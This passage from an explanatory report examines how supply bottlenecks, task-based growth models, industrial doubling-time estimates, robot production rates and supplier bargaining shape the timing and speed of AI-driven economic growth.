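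China's leverage comes more from its refineries than from its reserves. It has about 52% of known rare-earth reserves but does 90% of the processing. Refineries extract gallium from aluminium ores, and Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing processing of those ores and of zinc could supply five times current gallium production. Other countries could build the missing capacity, and companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States since the controls began.

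Manufacturers can also use less of the heavy rare earths. The US Department of Energy estimates that if the price doubled, manufacturers would use about 43% less in certain magnets (an elasticity of about 0.8), but they would still need some. Recyclers collect less than 5% of old magnets, and ferrite magnets have only about a tenth of the strength of the best rare-earth ones.

New refineries risk opening just as China relaxes its export controls. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal became available. A pause in export controls helps magnet buyers immediately, but it lowers the price that a competing refinery can expect, which may prolong the buyers' dependence on China. Akimitsu recommends that governments guarantee purchases or a minimum price, so that a refinery can survive a price war. For rare-earth processing, which would take years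 to rebuild elsewhere, he recommends stockpiles as well.

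## What models with slow sectors predict about timing

Shortages of memory, turbines and refined metals have so far delayed parts of the AI build-out by a few years. Growth economists study the same problem across a whole economy and over decades. Their models combine many tasks into a single output and let machines take over one task after another. Their dates for very fast growth range from the late 2030s to the next century, mostly because the economists disagree about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks.

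### An economy made of tasks

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either people or machines can do each task, and competing firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm switches a task to machines once

machine productivity / cost of a machine ≥ worker productivity / wage

The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so a slow task limits how much all the others can add to output. Some of the evidence for a value below one comes from computers. Computing power has grown enormously, but the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computers easily replaced other inputs, their share should have risen.

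Jones and Tonetti use this structure to explain past productivity growth, meaning growth in output that doesn't come from using more labour or capital:

productivity growth = general improvement + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

Machines' lead is how many percentage points faster their productivity at a task grows each year than people's. For US private business since 1950, the equation is roughly 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%. Nearly all productivity growth therefore came from machines improving at tasks they had already taken over. Automating a task brings no immediate gain, because firms switch when a machine costs the same as a worker. But if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the sector would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth.

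The least certain input is the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 or more essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years, a measurement they call "heroic". By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half as high, their lower bound for machines' lead would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

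### Two speeds and three endings

Jones and Tonetti add research to their model to forecast growth. Part of the economy's output goes to research, which produces ideas that make machines more productive and let firms automate more tasks. This raises output, which funds more research, a feedback loop they call a flywheel.

The model has a slower and a faster version. In the slower one, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business. In the faster one, the whole economy automates like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. In both versions, people get only 0.5% better at their tasks each year.

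Each version has three possible endings: machines eventually take over every task, people always keep 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

| | Slower version | Faster version |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person at the start (2020) | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
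| If machines take over every task | growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | income becomes infinite just before 2060 |
| If people keep 3% of tasks | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

No real economy can have infinite income. The model contains no land, ore or other fixed resource, so the date only marks when growth would become too fast for the model to describe.

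The dates also depend on estimates that are still changing. In the January 2026 version, which used an elasticity of 0.5, growth in the slower case eventually exploded. In the March version, which has the figures above, growth in that case climbs very slowly towards 19% a year if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports a later fast scenario with 13% growth by 2040, and Jones and Tonetti published a further version in November. The fast simulation also starts in 2020 with growth already at twice its historical trend. If automation at that speed began only in 2027, the explosion would move to about 2067, all else equal.

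### Why the last tasks take so long

If the tasks that machines do cost almost nothing and people can move freely between the rest, the ceiling on output described earlier is proportional to

(1 / share of tasks left to people)^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.3, the ceiling rises as follows from its level in 2023:

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|
| 81% | 1 |
| 90% | 2.5 |
| 95% | 6.7 |
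| 99% | 67 |
| 99.9% | 1,800 |
| 100% | none |

Automating the nine percentage points from 81% to 90% raises the ceiling 2.5-fold, while automating the nine from 90% to 99% raises it 27-fold. The gains in the model therefore look small for a long time and become very large as automation approaches 100%.

At the historical rate of 1.7% a year, the share of tasks left to people halves only every 41 years, and the ceiling rises by about 2.4% a year. At 4% a year, the rate in the computer industry, the share halves every 17 years and the ceiling rises by 5.7% a year. Growth explodes only if the flywheel keeps speeding up automation. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of this feedback with

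Φ ≈ (people's yearly improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / initial growth of total output

In the slower version, Φ is (0.5% + 1.43 × 1.7%)/3%, or about 1. In the faster version, with an automation rate of 4%, it is about 2. When Φ is above 1, each round of growth makes the next one faster, and the time until growth explodes is very roughly 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth of income per person). For the faster version, this formula gives 23 years, while the full simulation, which tracks capital and ideas separately, gives nearly 40 years.

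The same arithmetic helps compare forecasts. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4% to 5% more reasonable, although they believe an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than the model allows, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. With σ at 0.3, growth of 4.5% requires machines to take over about 3% of the remaining human tasks each year, a slower rate than in the computer industry. Growth of 30% requires them to take over about 18% each year, more than ten times the rate since 1950.

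### Will machines take over every bottleneck?

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) argues that the last essential tasks will not stay with people forever. Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can keep growing only if that work expands or its price rises without limit. Producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are likely examples. *Supplementary* work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay fixed while everything else grows.

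The argument assumes that AI with enough computing power can do any kind of work, including physical work through machines it controls, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

Suppose only people could do the work in one bottleneck. The rest of the economy would grow while the amount of this work stayed fixed, so an extra hour of it would become more and more valuable. At some point that hour would be worth more than the computing power needed to replace it, and firms would automate the work. They would eventually automate every bottleneck this way, though people might keep some supplementary work. From then on, output would grow as fast as computing power, and nobody could earn more than the cost of doing their work by computer.

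This result describes where the economy ends up but not when it gets there. It also takes the growth of computing power as given, so it leaves out the companies that make chips and lithography machines.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) replies that physical work could remain a bottleneck for much longer. Moravec's paradox is that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, but do well at things people find hard, such as mathematics. In the paper's example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as an hour of mental work. If computing power grows by about 22% a year, machines can do all the mental work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92. Between those two points, people earn about half of all income.

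The 80-year gap depends heavily on the growth rate. Growiec cites an estimate that the world's general-purpose computing capacity had grown by 58% a year since the 1980s. At that rate, Bara's two dates would come after about 5 and 40 years.

Bara also describes Restrepo's model as assuming the same automation cost for every task, but the model lets the cost vary. They actually disagree about whether some essential physical task is impossible to automate at any cost, or whether computing power will stop growing. If either is true, people could keep the task and a share of income permanently. If the task is just very expensive to automate, Restrepo's conclusion still holds, but at a later date.

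Growth can continue even with a permanent physical bottleneck. In Bara's example, people do all the physical work, and mental and physical work have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of one. Output then grows half as fast as computing power, or about 10% a year. With an elasticity of 0.3, the fixed amount of physical work would cap output.

### From complements to substitutes

Growiec examines what changes when machines can do the last essential step of a task that still needs people. Suppose a robot joint takes an hour of machining and an hour of cable threading, and machines can do only the machining. With 100 people threading cables, a factory with plenty of machines makes 100 joints an hour, and it can make more only by adding workers. Once machines can thread cables too, two more machines add a joint an hour without any more workers.

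In the general version of the model, steps complement each other, but people and machines can replace each other within a step. As long as one essential step needs people, people's share of income rises towards 100% as machines accumulate, and growth eventually stops unless the number of workers or their productivity increases. When machines can do every step, people's share falls towards zero and growth continues without them. Permanent stagnation therefore requires an essential step that nobody can ever fully automate.

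Growiec illustrates the switch with photography. Kodak employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, while a team of fifteen founded Instagram in 2010 and sold it two years later for over $1 billion. The comparison shows how far one firm can automate while its suppliers still need people. It is less convincing as an example of full automation, because Instagram's users needed phones and networks that other companies' workers had built.

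A supplier whose workers do the last unautomated step has the most bargaining power just before automation of that step removes it. If the supplier expects this, it has good reason to offer its customers a long contract, which they have good reason to refuse.

### The cost of growing quickly

Even when machines can do every task, someone still has to build enough of them. *GATE*, a model by the research group Epoch AI, represents this constraint with *adjustment costs*, which make new capital more expensive the faster it is added. The model applies these costs to both computing equipment and other capital.

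In a common form of such costs, the extra expense rises with the square of the growth rate. If expanding factories worth 100 by 10% costs an extra 1, doubling them within a year costs an extra 100. Spreading the doubling evenly over two years costs an extra 41. An economy with these costs still grows quickly when the rewards are high, but it can't reach its new size immediately.

Adjustment costs represent overtime and rushed construction well, but they are much less suited to the wait for an export licence, because a buyer may be unable to shorten it at any price.

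*GATE* also lets users include a fixed input, such as land, and choose whether displaced workers move smoothly to other tasks or leave the workforce permanently. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model leaves out several other possible bottlenecks. It doesn't limit the amount or quality of AI training data. It also doesn't account for manual and cognitive work differing in how hard they are to automate, so it can't show robots lagging behind software for that reason. The model doesn't add new tasks as old ones disappear, and it gives users only limited control over how labour, capital and fixed resources depend on each other.

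A single planner makes all the investment decisions in *GATE*. Epoch AI chose this to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how markets work, especially the markets for developing and using AI.

One optional setting makes the planner ignore part of the benefit of AI research, so the economy invests too little in it. A supplier that fears hold-up in bargaining also invests too little, because it expects to lose part of the return on its plant. But the setting applies only to research, so it can't show how much capacity suppliers would leave unbuilt.

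### Fast growth without full automation

Weak links don't imply that growth must stay slow until machines can do everything. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* makes this point with a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, in which the size of the largest AI training run determines how many tasks AI can do. The essay sets a permanent limit on the share of tasks open to AI, since regulation or a preference for human work might protect the rest:

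| Largest share of tasks AI can do | World growth first reaches 10% a year | Time it stays at 10% or more | Peak yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2037 | no end | 85% |
| 95% | 2037 | about 47 years | 71% |
| 80% | 2038 | about 14 years | 44% |
| 60% | 2038 | about 10 years | 23% |
| 40% | 2044 | about 5 years | 12% |
| 20% | never | – | 6% |

The tasks that improve most slowly determine long-run growth whenever there is a limit on automation. But even if AI could never do 40% of tasks, the world economy would first have about a decade of double-digit growth.

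Jones and Tonetti's framework allows such a burst too. Raising the automated share from 81% to 95% lifts the ceiling on output 6.7-fold. If that increase in automation took seven years, output could grow by about 31% a year, and if it took 50 years, by about 4%. So the two sides can agree that the last 5% of tasks eventually limits growth and still expect very different growth over the next twenty years.

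The essay also considers tasks that AI can eventually do but that need far larger training runs. If 10% of tasks need up to a thousand times as much computing power as the rest, full automation comes six years after growth reaches 10%. If half of all tasks need up to a billion times as much, the gap is 41 years. In some of these cases, growth peaks before full automation.

Davidson's model is better evidence that a burst is possible than of when it would happen. The size of a training run is a poor guide to how long it takes to build robots or change a port's labour contract. The essay stresses that growth depends on how widely firms use AI as well as on what AI can do.

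Newer work on research and innovation also emphasizes the speed of automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model of AI research in which growth slows if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly.

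### Adoption in bundles

The models so far let firms automate one task at a time. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) explains why firms may automate several at once. In O-ring production, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a product's quality is found by multiplying the qualities of all its tasks, so one badly done task can ruin it. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, and automating one leaves more time for the others.

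Suppose a product is worth $1,000 times the quality of each of its three tasks, and the quality of a worker's task equals the share of the worker's time spent on it. A worker who does all three achieves a quality of one-third on each, so the product is worth $37. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 0.5 and costs $100 per task:

| Tasks automated | Value of the product | Gain over no automation | Cost of machines |
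|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $37 | – | – |
| 1 | $125 | $88 | $100 |
| 2 | $250 | $213 | $200 |

Automating one task loses money, but automating two is profitable. With a machine quality of 0.48, automating two would not be profitable either, so a tiny improvement in quality takes the firm from automating no tasks to automating two.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds a similar threshold through a different mechanism. The benefit of automating a step depends on whether AI can also do the neighboring steps in the workflow, and the gains arrive only once AI is good enough to handle longer chains of steps.

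These results concern a worker's tasks or the steps in a workflow, so they apply to separate firms only by analogy. A worker freed from one task can spend the time on another, but a magnet maker that automates doesn't free anyone to work in its customer's motor plant. A single firm can also buy both machines and keep the net gain of $13, while two firms that each owned one of the tasks would have to coordinate their purchases and agree on how to share the $213. If the analogy holds, supply chains would also automate in jumps, but possibly later than they would under one owner.

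### What bargaining would change

None of the growth models above includes a supplier that can hold out for a better price. Most assume competitive prices, and *GATE* has a planner in place of markets. Bargaining would affect their dates in different ways:

| Model | How it handles prices | What could delay its date | What would stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Competitive | Markups on machines, refusals to sell | An essential task that needs people limits growth |
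| Restrepo | Competitive | Slower growth of computing power | Firms automate every bottleneck if computing power keeps growing |
| Bara | Competitive | Slower growth of computing power | People keep any essential task that machines can't do at any cost |
| Growiec | Competitive | A refusal to let machines do the last step | People and machines become substitutes once machines do every step |
| *GATE* | Planner | Hold-up that discourages investment | Faster expansion costs more |

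A markup can delay automation or bring it forward, depending on who charges it. In the slower version of Jones and Tonetti's model, machines' productivity relative to people's rises by 3.6% a year, and wages rise by roughly 2% a year relative to the cost of machines. Human work therefore becomes about 5.6% more expensive each year compared with machine work. If machine makers charged 20% above the competitive price, firms would automate each task about three years later, and if they charged double, about 12 years later. In the faster version, these delays shrink to roughly one and five years.

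By contrast, if a supplier that still uses people raised its price by 20%, its customers would find it worthwhile to automate its work about three years sooner. These estimates leave out the flywheel, which would also slow down if higher machine prices reduced investment and research.

A one-time price increase delays automation much less than slower growth in supply does. If chip makers' prices halved the amount of computing power in Bara's example but it kept growing by 22% a year, both dates would be about three and a half years later. If computing power instead grew by only 15% a year, automating physical work would take 132 years rather than 92. A chip supplier that limits how fast capacity can expand is therefore a greater obstacle than one that charges a high but stable markup.

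A refusal to sell can be even more serious, because other inputs can't make up for a missing weak link. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* warns that damage to a single link can be very costly, and withholding an essential input could have a similar effect. A supplier that gives in after a year mainly delays automation by up to about a year, but if it never gives in and nobody can replace it, the economy has a task that can never be automated.

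How soon that would show depends on how fast other tasks are automated. In Jones and Tonetti's slower version, growth is almost the same for the next 75 years whether or not people keep the last 3% of tasks, because so many other tasks are not yet automated. In the faster version, whether people keep those tasks determines whether growth explodes before 2060. A union or supplier that controls one of the last tasks could therefore collect a large income for decades before its refusal had much effect on economy-wide growth. A supplier of something that machines already need, such as magnets or chips, could cause delays immediately.

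## How fast a fully automated industry could grow

If machines could make every input they use, people would no longer limit growth. Growth would depend on how quickly mines, power stations and factories could together duplicate themselves. Binder's estimate of about a year combines two older ideas. The first is *input-output analysis*, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s to track what each industry buys from every other. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points. The second is the mathematician John von Neumann's calculation of the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it makes.

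### A sector that makes machines and materials

Suppose an automated sector makes two goods and uses up both of them in production:

| | Machines used | Materials used |
|---|---|---|
| To make one machine | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| To make one unit of materials | 0.2 | 0.3 |

With 60 machines and 60 units of materials, the sector can make 100 of each. Making the new machines uses 40 of the old machines and 30 units of materials, and making the new materials uses the other 20 machines and 30 units. The sector therefore grows by a factor of 100/60, or about 1.67, per period.

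To find this rate without guessing the right starting mix, let m and s be the machines and materials made in a period, and let λ be the fraction of those amounts that the sector needs at the start:

0.4m + 0.2s = λm

0.3m + 0.3s = λs

The solution is λ = 0.6, with equal amounts of the two goods, and the growth factor is 1/λ. No other mix can sustain faster growth. A sector that starts with the wrong mix has to correct it before it can sustain this rate.

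Now suppose the sector buys all its materials from non-automated suppliers, and outside investors pay for them. Each new machine uses up only 0.4 of an old one, so the number of machines can grow 2.5-fold per period. But each machine still needs 0.3 units of materials, so the sector can never make more machines than the suppliers' output divided by 0.3. If they supply 300 units per period, the limit is 1,000 machines. Starting from 10 machines, the two arrangements compare as follows:

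| Period | Machines, if the sector makes its own materials | Machines, if it buys them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 46 | 156 |
| 5 | 129 | 977 |
| 6 | 214 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 992 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,654 | 1,000 |

Buying from outside suppliers helps the sector grow faster at first but later limits its growth. The sector can get past this limit by making some materials itself while it keeps buying the 300 units. If it starts doing so in period 6, it can have about 1,390 machines by period 8, which would take a self-sufficient sector almost ten periods. The sector grows fastest if it buys materials early on and learns to make them before the suppliers reach their limit.

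The suppliers' price affects growth too. If the sector pays p of its own machines for each unit of materials, and the suppliers don't use those machines to expand production, it grows by a factor of

1/(0.4 + 0.3p)

If the sector buys its materials at a price of one-third of a machine, the number of machines doubles each period. At two-thirds, the number grows by a factor of 1.67 each period, the same as when the sector makes its own materials. At any higher price, a sector that could make its own materials would grow faster by doing so.

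### Doubling every year

Binder's calculation covers 402 US industries rather than two goods and uses 2017 production methods. In it, robots and computers take over all human work, but technology doesn't otherwise improve. Output then doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years when construction delays are included.

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows how each obstacle adds to the doubling time. In this table, each row also includes the obstacles above it:

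| Assumption | Today's operating hours | Plants staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing at realistic cost | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume a typical share of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

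Consumption affects the doubling time most, while the cost of robots affects it surprisingly little. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years for plants that run around the clock. Results are broadly similar for other rich countries. With free labour and a coarser set of tables, output doubles in 1.3 years in the United States, 1.4 in Japan and 1.8 in Germany.

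The growth estimate may be too low because it uses methods from 2017, which firms chose when labour was expensive. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers but less machinery per ton of steel, which would be an advantage if robots were cheap. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes industries can drop offices and payroll systems, use shorter-lived equipment and return to some older methods. Its central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months, though several of the adjustments are rough.

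In weak-link models such as Jones and Tonetti's, explosive growth comes decades later, if at all, because people keep doing some essential tasks for a long time. Binder's analysis starts when people no longer do any of these tasks. His result is good evidence that physical production could grow very quickly after full automation, but not evidence of when full automation will arrive.

### The slower start

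The US economy has the wrong mix of industries to grow at the maximum rate. Machinery makes up 1.1% of its output but would make up 17.1% in an economy growing that fast. Construction would rise from 4.7% to 19.5%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robots would make up only 1.4%. Early on, builders, toolmakers and metal producers would therefore be in greater demand than robot makers.

Binder expects that if AI that could do all human work arrived today, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, idle factories would restart, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

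The outside economy funds the automated sector's start. In a simple model of the transition in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, total output doubles after about five years if investors put 13% of GDP into the automated sector each year, and after about twelve if they put in only 0.1%. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about seven years because the sector soon grows mostly from its own output. But the model assumes that money can buy whatever the sector needs, so this result is less encouraging for an automated firm that lacks a particular machine than for one that lacks money.

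### How quickly robots could multiply

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how long a doubling would take if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies.

Davidson and Hadshar first estimate the doubling time by comparing factories' output with their equipment. US manufacturing produced $2.60 of value in 2022 for every $5.40 of physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. They expect the gains from running factories around the clock to outweigh the cost of replacing workers, and better management by AI to cut the doubling time to a year or less.

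The second method starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that makes it. Doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories within weeks, at great expense. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, then lower it to about one because AI would also replace the people who design and manage production. They trust this method less than the first, and conclude more cautiously that initial doublings would take "a few years, rather than months or decades."

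*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats the payback time as closer to an upper limit on the doubling time. Returns of 200% a year would attract so much outside money that robot makers wouldn't have to wait for their existing robots to pay for new ones. Production would then grow as fast as anyone could build robots, at least until the market was saturated.

Denain and Rivière, writing for Epoch AI, estimate how quickly that might be from actual production:

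| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid figure is a poor guide because growth started from so few robots, and many buyers want them for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière also looked at surges in demand, such as those for American fighter planes in the Second World War and for drones in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor of production by 1.4 to 2.2. With a similar surge, robot arms, drones and wheeled robots could double in 10 to 16 months.

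The supply of precision gears currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, even if every suitable gear goes into a humanoid. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. They assume people run the factories, and they leave out robots that help build other robots, so their figures describe the period when non-automated suppliers matter most.

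In Binder's transition model, more than 20 million robots are in use after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. The first figure is roughly consistent with a few years of production at the upper end of Denain and Rivière's range. The second depends on robots building robots, for which there is no comparable evidence.

### Inputs from outside the automated sector

Binder writes that the automated sector "needs no human labor or inputs from the nonautomated economy." This describes the finished sector, and it follows from his treating the United States as a closed economy in which machines do all the work. In effect, his calculation assumes that the country makes everything it now imports, using American methods. An American firm that needs a Dutch lithography machine or Chinese dysprosium can't assume that it could get them at home.

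Binder's tables can hide such inputs, which is also why they can't settle the dispute over a self-contained industrial core.

In the comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested that the most advanced chips might be the hardest thing to double every year. Binder replied that chips are a small fraction of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could make up for long lead times by building more plants at once. He added that he hadn't investigated this in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden within a larger sector in the data. Another reader thought that firms could expand production of less advanced chips much more easily than they could expand lithography for the most advanced ones.

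Binder's reply is persuasive for an economy that is already growing in the right proportions. But early on, an industry's small size helps little, because buyers can't get extra supply from plants that haven't been built yet, as the memory shortage of 2026 showed.

Non-automated suppliers could also use AI to expand faster. Davidson and Hadshar think that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. They expect a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office staff who move into manual jobs. If suppliers could achieve this tenfold increase quickly enough, they could keep up for more than three years with an automated sector that doubles every year.

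The tripling looks too high. According to the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one of the best plants in a typical industry gets about 50% more from its inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of the variation between plants comes from things AI might improve, such as management. If better-run firms added a third of that 50%, or about 17%, instead of 200%, the total gain would be a little under fivefold, enough for just over two years.

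### One human task in 20

Binder estimates that an economy that still needed people for one task in 20 could grow 20-fold by moving freed workers to that task. If the economy doubled every year, that growth would take 4.3 years, which Binder thinks is probably long enough to automate the last task too.

The result depends on how many of the freed workers can do the job. Suppose each task initially takes the same number of people:

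| Share of freed workers who can do the last task | Growth before workers run short | Time at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20-fold | 4.3 years |
| 50% | 10.5-fold | 3.4 years |
| 10% | 2.9-fold | 1.5 years |
| 1% | 1.2-fold | 3 months |

A large share of the workforce could probably, in time, learn to drive a truck or fit cables. The last row may be more realistic for tuning a chip plant. Demand for such skills would also rise faster than total output, because machinery's share of output would have to grow about 16-fold. An economy that still needed people with special skills to build machines would therefore run short of them well before its output had grown 20-fold.

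The number of capable workers also doesn't matter if a union or professional body controls entry to the job and keeps the number of people doing it near its starting level.

### Energy and raw-material prices

One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that robot factories need energy and raw materials, whose prices "will skyrocket" as soon as demand jumps. Cheap robot labour would make land and capital more expensive because they complement it. New mines also take a long time to open. The reader cited averages of more than a decade to find a deposit and show that it is worth mining, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction and starting production. High interest rates would make these delays more expensive.

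Davidson replied that the estimates already account for extracting resources, since they cover the time today's capital would take to mine the materials for a second set of itself and build it. He also argued that slow mine construction need not mean slow growth. If a mine takes three years to build and the number of robots doubles every year, builders can start enough mines to produce eight times as much metal three years later. On interest rates, he answered that robot makers would have large revenues and could build cheaper equipment that doesn't last as long.

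The reply about mines is correct for later years but not for the first three, when robot makers have to rely on existing mines, scrap metal and whatever they can buy from other users. It also depends on mine owners starting to build for eight times today's demand before that demand exists, which they might refuse to do without the kind of purchase guarantee that Micron's customers gave. The reader's prediction of soaring prices is therefore plausible for the start of the boom, when Binder also expects prices to rise.

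In the longer run, metals seem a minor problem. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's data. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed five times as much capital per ton, the maximum growth rate would fall only from 79% to 78% a year. Even dysprosium is physically available, although producing ten times as much would mean digging up large amounts of other rare earths that nobody wants. However, the growth estimate accounts only for the capital that mines need, not for whether governments would grant export licences.

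Energy is a bigger limit. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that there is enough oil to double the world's capital but not to increase it fivefold with today's methods. For plants that run around the clock and reinvest all their output, before construction delays, it gives these doubling times:

| Energy supply | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Today's mix | 11 months |
| Today's mix, if oil and gas need five times as much capital | 14 months |
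| Nuclear, at 2030 costs | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of battery storage, at 2030 costs | 18 months |

Binder accepted a reader's point that four hours of storage isn't enough, so the solar figure is too optimistic. Another reader noted that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy needed to make its replacement. A sector powered only by today's panels therefore couldn't double in less time than that, though it could grow faster at first by buying electricity from existing power stations. Better panels would allow faster doubling.

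### How suppliers spend their gains

A high price for copper or electricity only transfers income from the automated firm to the supplier, so its effect on growth depends on what the supplier does with the money.

Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. Growth is roughly proportional to the share reinvested, so this implies ten months if the economy reinvests everything. The same rule applies to bargaining. Suppose automated firms reinvest all the income they keep, their suppliers receive a share b of total output as extra profit, and the suppliers consume a fraction c of it. The doubling time is then

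10 months / (1 − bc)

| Suppliers' share of output | They consume it all | They consume half | They reinvest it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 months | 10.5 months | 10 months |
| 25% | 13.3 months | 11.4 months | 10 months |
| 50% | 20 months | 13.3 months | 10 months |

A non-automated supplier that wins half of all output barely slows growth if it reinvests that share in automated production, though it may end up owning half the economy. A supplier that wins a quarter and spends it on yachts and villas slows growth more, because building them uses steel, motors and construction robots that could have built factories.

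Suppliers can even speed up growth if they reinvest a larger share of their income than the firms that pay them. If automated firms reinvest half their income, output doubles in 20 months. If a quarter of output then goes to suppliers that reinvest 80% of it, the doubling time falls to about 17 months.

The first use of the money may not show its eventual effect. If a mine owner buys land with the profits, the purchase uses up no machines, and its effect depends on what the seller does with the money. Similarly, when Micron returns cash to its shareholders, they may spend it or buy shares in a robot maker.

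Workers would probably consume more of a given gain than owners would. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* assumes that people spend most of their income from work and save most of their income from capital, so scarcity rents on capital go into new investment. If that is right, a large pay rise for dockworkers would slow growth more than an equally large profit for a chip maker. But owners who become extremely rich within a few years might behave differently.

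Suppliers' spending also matters less at the start, when an automated sector that pays half its income to suppliers can replace that money with outside investment. In Binder's transition model, reinvesting more than about 70% of total output doesn't speed up the first doubling of electricity, because machine makers and builders can't expand faster. With plants running around the clock and no construction delays, that doubling takes 2.4 years at 70%, 2.6 years at 50% and 3.8 years at 30%. Suppliers could therefore consume a substantial part of the gains for the first few years without slowing growth much, as long as they kept delivering.

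### The cost of a six-month delay

When deliveries stop, what suppliers do with their money no longer matters. If output doubles every year and a dispute halts all growth for six months, output at any later date is lower by

1 − 2^(−0.5) = 29%

In an economy growing by 2% a year, the same six-month delay would reduce output by about 1%. In an economy that doubles every year, the percentage loss stays the same in later years, but the absolute loss doubles annually. Starting from an output of 100, that economy would produce 566 instead of 800 after three years, and 2,263 instead of 3,200 after five.

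A rival that avoided the dispute would stay 41% larger. Binder makes the same point about countries, where one with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as the other. Because automated firms risk falling behind, they have a strong reason to pay for a quick agreement, which gives suppliers a strong reason to ask for more.

Most disputes would cause a loss of less than 29%, because few inputs are as widely needed as electricity, so most would stop only part of the sector. A robot maker waiting for magnets can still build its next factory, and it may partly catch up once deliveries resume.

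Repeated disputes are worse. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a simple formula for a permanent delay of L years between making equipment and putting it to use. If a is the growth rate without the delay, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

Suppose every new plant has to wait an extra six months while its owner negotiates with suppliers. A doubling time of one year then becomes about 1.3 years. The loss from a single dispute stays at 29%, but this one grows:

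| | Growth in output over five years |
|---|---|
| No delay | 32-fold |
| One six-month stop | 23-fold |
| Six months of negotiation for every new plant | 14-fold |

A two-year delay for each plant raises the doubling time from one year to two. Making all equipment twice as productive would then cut the doubling time only to about 1.4 years, compared with six months if there were no delay. A fast-growing firm therefore has good reason to sign one long contract that covers future plants, even at a high price, rather than bargain again for each one.
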